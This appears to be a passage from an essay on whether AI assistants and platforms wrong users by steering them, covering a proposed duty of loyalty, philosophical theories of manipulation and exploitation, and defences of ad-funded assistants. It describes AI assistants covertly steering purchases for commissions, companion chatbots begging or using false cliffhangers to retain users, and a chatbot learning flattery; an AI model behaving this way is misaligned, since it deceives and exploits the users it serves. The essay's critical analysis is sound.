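All these consumer laws treat the operator as a business dealing with a customer, free to pursue its own interests within limits. In *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman*, Owens and Law (2026) of the Groundwork Collaborative, an American advocacy group, argue for holding AI agents to a higher standard. They point out that the law already requires people who act for others, such as lawyers and estate agents, to put the client's interests first. An estate agent cannot represent both the buyer and the seller, because one wants a low price and the other a high one. Under the same rule, an AI agent that books a holiday would have to find the cheapest flight that meets the user's needs, whatever commission another airline offered.

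The main advantage of such a duty is that users would not have to prove significant harm. A human agent who takes a secret commission generally has to hand it over even if the client lost nothing. An assistant that cost ten million users €5 each would probably escape the AI Act's ban, but under a duty of loyalty its operator could have to hand over every commission it had concealed. In the earlier commission example, a loyal assistant would have to tell users the truth, so they would keep the full value of the information.

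Owens and Law cite Walmart's chief executive, who told investors that shoppers who used the company's assistant, Sparky, spent about 35% more than those who did not. This is weak evidence of steering, because people with long shopping lists have more reason to use an assistant. Owens and Law also cite Wu and colleagues' study of sponsored flights, which is better evidence.

They expect AI companies to object that loyalty is too hard to specify for systems that even their developers do not fully understand. They answer that a company should not release an agent if it cannot make the agent act in good faith. That goes too far if it means an agent must never make a mistake, since human agents make mistakes too. But loyalty is mainly about conflicts of interest, and an operator can refuse commissions without understanding a neural network. The objection is stronger when an operator accepts commissions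 and promises that its model will ignore them, because instructions to serve only the customer did not reliably work in Wu and colleagues' tests.

Deciding which assistants should owe the duty is harder. A salesperson in a shop owes customers no loyalty, and customers know it. Sparky, which works on Walmart's own site, resembles a salesperson, while an assistant that a user chooses and trusts with her credit card resembles an agent. A general chatbot answering a question about mattresses is somewhere in between. A duty that began only when an assistant could spend the user's money would be easy to apply but would miss most paid advice. A duty that covered any assistant that appears impartial would require courts to decide what impressions users had formed.

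A human agent can usually accept a commission if the client agrees after full disclosure. If operators could get that agreement through their terms of use, the duty would protect users little more than a label does, and warnings and labels made only a small difference in Salvi and colleagues' experiment. Legislators could prohibit users from waiving the duty, but operators would then lose commissions that might have paid for free assistants, and some users would have to pay for the advice.

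## When steering wrongs the user

The rule on agents' secret commissions shows that steering can legally wrong a person even if she loses nothing. Philosophers disagree about what makes it wrong. Some point to how the influence works on her mind and others to how she and the operator divide the gains, so an operator can wrong her on one view but not on the other.

### Influence the user cannot see

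*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence on a person's decisions, usually by exploiting a weakness in how that person makes them. In its example, the manager of a car dealership wants her sales staff to work late in summer. She can argue that shoppers stay out longer on light evenings, so the staff would earn more commission, or she can offer overtime pay. Both are persuasion, because the staff know what she wants and can refuse. If she threatens to sack them and they have no acceptable alternative, she coerces them, but they still know why they are staying late. If she is bluffing and has no authority to sack anyone, she manipulates them.

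Manipulation does not require a lie. Someone can wear down a partner's resolve by mentioning an old grievance at the right moment, without saying anything false. Manipulation depends on the target being unaware of the influence, or on the influence defeating assumptions she could normally rely on. A companion paper, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), accepts that manipulation can cost people money but regards the damage to their autonomy as the deeper harm.

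Two examples about a martini lover who ought not to drink show that whether influence is manipulative depends largely on whether it is hidden. Friends who parade martinis in front of her do not manipulate her, because she can see what they are doing. But friends who know she worries about her weight do manipulate her if they post articles about the calories in alcohol where she will come across them, even though she ends up making what she agrees is the better choice.

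An assistant can therefore manipulate a buyer even by recommending the right product. If a manufacturer secretly pays for a laptop recommendation, and the buyer would have chosen that laptop anyway after an hour's research, she gets the same laptop and saves an hour. Susser and colleagues would still object, because they hold that manipulation interferes with how a person decides, whatever the outcome. They quote the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who wants to choose his own furniture even though a decorator might do it better. The comparison doesn't quite fit, because a shopper who asks for a recommendation has already handed over part of the decision. Her complaint is that the assistant was selling to her when she had trusted it to advise her.

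The legal scholar Cass Sunstein doubts that anyone can say what must be visible for an influence not to count as hidden. Susser and colleagues answer that a government that puts graphic warnings on cigarette packets need not explain the psychology that makes them work, because smokers can guess roughly why the warnings are there. But if the alcohol lobby had paid for the warnings in order to turn smokers into drinkers, smokers would guess wrong and the influence would be hidden.

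By that standard, an accurate label may still leave an advertisement's influence hidden. The label "Sponsored" shows a reader that an advertiser is behind the message, but not why she is seeing it now. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on a leaked Facebook document about detecting when teenagers felt "defeated" or "useless". Facebook called the report misleading and said it did not offer these insights for targeting advertisements. If an advertiser did time its message to such feelings, the reader would still misunderstand what was happening to her, even with an accurate label.

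Badges are easier to judge. Stack Overflow publishes the thresholds, so a badge is an open incentive and counts as persuasion. Uber's messages to drivers are harder to judge. Susser and colleagues cite reports that drivers who tried to log off might see "you're $10 away from making $330!" The driver can see the message, but nothing happens at $330. The message works because people dislike stopping just short of a goal, and that influence is hidden unless she realises this. Susser and colleagues say only that some of Uber's methods "may verge on manipulative".

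When Uber separated pay from fares without disclosing how it calculated pay, drivers who still assumed they received a fixed percentage of the fare were mistaken. Once they learned of the change, much less was hidden from them, although their pay may have been the same. If the drivers' complaint is about pay, this definition does not capture it.

### A plea the user sees through

Susser and colleagues also deny that a blatant guilt trip is manipulation. Someone who recognises it and gives in has either faced pressure she could not resist, which is coercion, or acted on a bad reason. So a companion chatbot that begs a user to stay does not manipulate her if she sees the plea for what it is. A cliffhanger that promises "one more thing" does manipulate her, because she doesn't know that the thing does not exist. But in De Freitas and colleagues' experiments, needy replies made people want to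 quit and the cliffhanger did not. Susser and colleagues could reply that people can only resent what they notice, which is a reason to worry more about the cliffhanger, but this reply gives little reason to object to the begging.

According to Susser and colleagues, the philosopher Robert Noggle holds that manipulators push people's beliefs, desires or emotions away from what is ideal, and that an emotion is ideal when it fits the situation. Guilt about hurting a chatbot does not fit if the chatbot cannot be hurt, so inducing that guilt would be manipulative. The friends who posted the calorie articles are a difficulty for Noggle's theory, because they seem to manipulate someone towards a better decision.

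Klenk argues in *(Online) Manipulation* that manipulation doesn't have to be hidden. One of his examples is Zaire, an expert in online marketing who has no plans for children. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows exactly how the targeting works and tries to ignore the advertisements, but she still begins to doubt her decision.

Klenk also argues that if manipulation must be hidden, whether a wrong occurred depends on whether the victim notices. A car salesman might appeal to a buyer's pride by asking what her colleagues would think if they saw her in that car. He would then have manipulated her only if she failed to see through him, although he behaves the same way whether or not she does. Requiring manipulation to be hidden also suggests that victims are partly to blame for not noticing, and that governments should teach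 users to be alert instead of restraining operators.

Susser and colleagues can answer part of this argument. They advise judging practices by whether the influencer tried to conceal the influence, exploit weaknesses and target individuals, even when the attempt fails. By that test, the salesman's attempt counts against him whether or not it works. The test still doesn't cover a chatbot that begs openly, because nobody is trying to conceal anything.

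Klenk proposes that people act manipulatively when they meet two conditions:

1. They aim to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method.
2. They disregard whether that method reveals to her any reasons she has for doing so.

A manipulator may believe that his target has excellent reasons to do what he wants, but showing her those reasons is not why he chooses his method. Klenk first called this carelessness, but in *Rethinking Manipulation* he prefers "indifference", because people took "careless" to mean lazy and many manipulators plan carefully.

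To apply the definition, one can ask whether an operator would have used the same method if it had revealed no reasons. Klenk's example is the meditation app Headspace, which sends users messages called Mindful Moments. If its designers would have sent them anyway, to keep people using the app, the messages are manipulative. If they chose them to remind users why meditating is worthwhile, they are not. (Klenk's text has the yes and the no the wrong way round at this point, but his definition leaves little doubt about what he means.)

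This test suits software that a company trains on engagement. If the company selects replies by how many messages follow, it will keep replies that give the user no reasons as readily as replies that do. Because the company chose that measure, begging, cliffhangers and flattery can all be manipulative under this test, even if nobody wrote or wanted them. Susser and colleagues count influence as manipulation only if someone intends it to be hidden, so by their definition the flattery that ChatGPT learned in 2025 was probably not manipulation.

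An obvious objection to Klenk's definition is that it covers far too much. It would count a supermarket as manipulative for putting chocolate beside the till without caring whether shoppers have a reason to eat it, and an advertiser as manipulative for choosing the wording of a labelled advertisement only for clicks. It may even cover badges, because a badge for 80 edits gives users a new reason to edit rather than revealing the one they already had, which is that editing helps readers. Klenk's wording does not settle whether announcing a new reason counts as revealing one. If it does, neither badges nor wages are manipulative, and if it does not, both are.

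He accepts that many sales would count as manipulation, along with much of what parents do to small children, and replies that manipulation is not always wrong. This reply saves the definition, but finding that an operator manipulated a user is then no longer enough to show that it wronged her.

### An unfair share of the gains

Drivers complain mostly about money, and philosophers discuss such complaints as exploitation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes harmful exploitation, which leaves the victim worse off, from mutually beneficial exploitation. Steering that meets the participation constraint can only be the second kind. *Exploitation's grounding problem* (Ferguson 2025) describes the standard account, on which this second kind is wrong because one party takes a greater share of the benefits than he ought to.

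It is hard to say what share that is. Suppose a passenger pays £15 for a trip that the driver would do for £6. A platform that can predict her minimum can keep the whole £9 difference, which looks unfair. An equal split of the £9 would pay her £10.50. But a driver whose minimum is £12 would get £13.50 under the same rule, so dividing the gains equally pays less to the person who needs the work more. A flat 25% commission offers both drivers £11.25, which the second would refuse because it is below their minimum.

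If fairness depends on how the gains are divided, badges are surprisingly unfair. Users do hours of useful work for a small mark beside their name, which is among the most lopsided of bargains. Yet few badge earners seem to feel exploited, probably because they wanted readers to benefit and much of the gain does go to readers. That defence does not extend to companies that trained language models on the contributors' work, unless the contributors wanted that too.

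A deeper difficulty with judging driver pay is what philosophers call the nonworseness problem. A platform does nothing wrong by offering a driver no trip, and a low offer that she freely accepts is better for her than no offer. If nobody else is affected, how can the low offer be wrong when the worse alternative is permissible?

One can answer that some duties begin only when people choose to deal with each other. A landlord may leave a flat empty, but if she lets it, she may not charge a Black tenant more than a white one, even if the Black tenant would rather pay the higher rent than go without. So a voluntary deal that benefits both sides can still be wrong. But the landlord's wrong is discrimination, so the example does not show that keeping most of the gains from a deal is wrong in itself, which is what critics of low pay need to show.

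Ferguson rejects the standard account and gives priority to invalid consent. In his view, the main question about a low offer is whether the driver validly consents to it. *Exploitation's grounding problem* argues that people do validly consent in many textbook cases of exploitation. If valid consent makes a transaction permissible, the transactions in those cases are not wrong.

If an Uber driver has a few seconds to decide on a trip and suspects that refusing it will mean fewer trips later, that is a better reason to doubt her consent than Uber's secrecy about the passenger's fare. The secrecy is a weak reason because shops don't tell customers their wholesale prices either, and people don't generally think this invalidates the sale.

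Exploitation can also come from the rules rather than from any single bargain. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls exploitation structural when the "rules of the game" unfairly benefit one group at another's expense. Because an operator writes the rules, it can hardly defend them by saying it applied them consistently.

### What incentives do to people

The political theorist Ruth Grant argues in *Ethics and Incentives* (2006) that incentives are a form of power as well as a trade, because like coercion and persuasion they let some people get others to do what they want. *Strings Attached*, a Times Higher Education review of a book by Grant, gives the sceptic's case that an incentive is a voluntary trade that satisfies both parties, so an economist might see nothing to judge in a reward offered openly. Grant would judge incentives by their purpose, by whether people respond voluntarily, and by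 their effect on the character of everyone involved.

If all three methods are forms of power, none of them is automatically legitimate. A Cato Institute review gives the examples of a homeowner who legitimately coerces an intruder into leaving at gunpoint and a young man who illegitimately persuades a rich widow to give him her money by charming her. Grant applies her standards to plea bargaining, payments to medical research subjects, conditions on International Monetary Fund loans and rewards for schoolchildren.

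Badges easily pass the first two standards, since tidier posts help readers and users lose nothing by ignoring a badge. They less clearly pass the third, because some users may have voted carelessly to earn the Electorate badge. Those users soon returned to their normal behavior, so any effect on their character was probably slight. GitHub's streak counter seems worse because it prompted token contributions.

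Driver pay is worse still. Mehmet, the London driver who used to go out to earn a set amount, told the TUC that he now leaves it to fate. A record of his pay and hours would not show that change. His story alone cannot show how common the change is, but Ruth Grant's book *Strings Attached* gives a reason to look for it. According to the Russell Sage Foundation's *An Interview with Ruth Grant*, the book questions whether constant incentives undermine "active, autonomous citizenship".

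Her standards are hard to apply to companies. Practically every commercial scheme meets the first standard, legitimate purpose, if making a profit counts as legitimate, and none does if it doesn't. The standard of character requires somebody to decide what good character is. A parent who refuses to pay a child for reading makes that judgement about a child they know, but an operator or a regulator would be making it about millions of strangers.

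### The normative gap

Mechanism designers can defend steering by arguing that a good mechanism lets people pursue their own aims and still produces a good result for everyone. In *The normative gap*, Hitzig (2019) examines this idea in public policy, using the algorithm that assigns Boston's children to public schools.

Economists helped redesign the school assignment system. Under the old rules, a family that put a popular school first and missed out could lose its second choice as well, so parents who understood the system did better than parents who ranked schools honestly. The new rules let parents rank schools honestly without that risk. This is fairer, but it doesn't help a family with no good school to rank.

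Hitzig argues that mechanism design can implement an elaborate "ideal" theory of justice, which describes a just society but not how to repair an unjust one. That omission matters in Boston, where schools had a long history of racial segregation. The normative gap is the difference between what policymakers want to achieve and the objective that economists design for. She sees the danger as political as well as technical, because a parent who thinks the outcome is unjust may no longer have anywhere to argue about it.

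Defenders can answer that every policy simplifies its goals, and that people can criticise a written objective more easily than an official's discretion. This is a good reply when the objective is public, but operators rarely publish what their systems maximise, so a driver or shopper usually can't see the objective in order to criticise it.

*Design choices*, by Viljoen, Goldenfein and McGuigan, extends the criticism to platforms. The classical designer does not know what people want and has to give them a reason to reveal it, which protects their freedom to choose. A platform can infer much of what people want from data, run constant experiments and adjust its rules to increase its own share.

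One of Viljoen and colleagues' examples is Google's search advertising, which steers advertisers. In a simple second-price auction with bids of $10 and $6, the winner pays $6. If Google has learned from earlier auctions what this bidder will pay, it can set a minimum price of $9, and the winner pays $9 instead. Bidding honestly is still the best strategy in any one auction, but it lets Google learn how much to charge next time. Viljoen and colleagues cite evidence that buyers in most of Google's search auctions pay the minimum price, which suggests that Google sets it with some skill.

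The criticism applies mainly to a company that maximises its own revenue while defending the system as efficient or good for everyone, because mechanism designers never promised that their tools would serve only the public.

### What the defences assume

Operators usually answer these criticisms with one of a few defences. Each depends on facts that may be true of one service but not another.

**Users can leave.** This defence assumes that users know about the steering, have somewhere better to go and can switch easily. All three are true of a Stack Overflow user who finds badges silly. A shopper who never learns of a commission has no reason to leave, and Platform X's drivers know the rules but have almost no other company to drive for. Susser and colleagues point out that someone with other job prospects can resist a threat of dismissal, while someone without them may not be able to. The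 same is true of a low offer. Uber may not have caused a driver's lack of alternatives, so making her a low offer is not necessarily coercion, but the fact that she could have refused is a much weaker defence in her case.

**They agreed to the terms.** This defence requires that users understood what they were agreeing to. Consent can excuse even hidden influence. If the martini lover had asked her friends to keep her from drinking by any means they liked, she could hardly complain about the articles. But she would have known who was going to influence her and for what purpose, and she would have chosen that purpose herself. Users can't learn any of this from a clause that lets a service "personalise your experience".

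**All commerce persuades.** This defends steering only if the user recognises that she is dealing with a seller and the seller has no unusual insight into her weaknesses. She can recognise a labelled advertisement, but not always a paid recommendation from an assistant that seems impartial. Susser and colleagues observe that a billboard plays on weaknesses nearly everyone shares, whereas online targeting can use weaknesses particular to one person. Klenk would agree that ordinary selling is often manipulative but deny that this makes manipulation acceptable. Susser and colleagues go further and suggest that people have always tolerated too much from advertisers, though they accept that votes need more protection than purchases.

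**Users are better off with the service than without it.** For this claim to hold, the particular user must actually be better off. It isn't enough that the average user is, or that she believes she is. Heidhues and colleagues, for example, describe a naive shopper who thinks she has gained when she buys a product she overrates. Even when the claim is true, it answers only the complaint that the user was left worse off. Susser and colleagues would say that the assistant manipulated the buyer of the right laptop, even though she was better off.

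**Advertising pays for free access.** This justifies steering only if the operator spends the money on access and needs that much steering to raise it. Hitzig, who wrote *The normative gap*, resigned from OpenAI over advertising. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) reports that she does not object to advertisements in themselves, because models are expensive to run. In *OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit*, she says the two outcomes she fears most are a technology that manipulates people who use it for free and one that benefits only those who can pay.

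She argues that there are other possibilities. One of her examples is MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative whose members govern its policies at a general assembly and decide case by case whether researchers may use their health data. Users of a chatbot might control its advertising in a similar way. They would then decide how much steering is acceptable, but somebody would still have to pay for the computing.

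### Why disclosure may not be enough

If steering wrongs users because it is hidden, an operator should be able to fix the wrong with a clear notice. Susser and colleagues write that once people become conscious of an influence, they take it into account like any other fact. Warnings and labels had only a small effect in Salvi and colleagues' experiment, which gives some reason to doubt this, although many readers still could not identify the sponsored books, and some may simply have liked what they chose. Users may also know that an influence exists without being able to correct for it. A shopper who overrates a product by £15 needs to know to subtract £15, and she cannot work out that amount from the word "Sponsored".

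Disclosure does even less about the other possible wrongs. A driver who learns that the platform keeps 40% of a fare may still have no better offer. An operator that chose a message only because it sells is just as indifferent to the user's reasons after adding a label. A notice can also make it seem that only the user is to blame, which was one of Klenk's reasons for rejecting the hidden-influence view.

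### Better off than what?

Arguments about whether steering harms users often depend on an unstated comparison. Suppose a hypothetical travel assistant costs $40 a year to run for each user. Its honest advice is worth $50 a year to the user. Selling its recommendations brings in $100 a year but lowers the value of the advice to $20. In this example, selling fewer recommendations reduces the income and the user's loss in proportion.

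| Alternative to the fully steered free service | Worth to the user | Effect of full steering on her |
|---|---|---|
| No service | $0 | $20 better off |
| Honest advice, at a price of $40 | $10 | $10 better off |
| Free, with just enough steering to cover the cost | $38 | $18 worse off |
| Free and honest | $50 | $30 worse off |

An operator will naturally compare its service with no service (the first row), and a critic will compare it with a free and honest one (the last row). Neither comparison is obviously right, because the first would excuse almost anything that leaves the user a dollar better off, and a free and honest service would lose the operator $40 a year on every user. The free-access defence should be judged by the third row, but only someone who has seen the operator's accounts can calculate it.

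Financial facts alone can't settle what a user's loss should morally be measured against. One reasonable approach is to ask what the operator led her to expect. If the operator presented the assistant as an impartial adviser, she can fairly measure her loss against honest advice, because she relied on getting it. If the operator presented it as a sales tool, she has less to complain about. An operator could therefore reduce what it owes users by announcing that its recommendations are for sale, though this would probably make them worth less to the companies that buy them.
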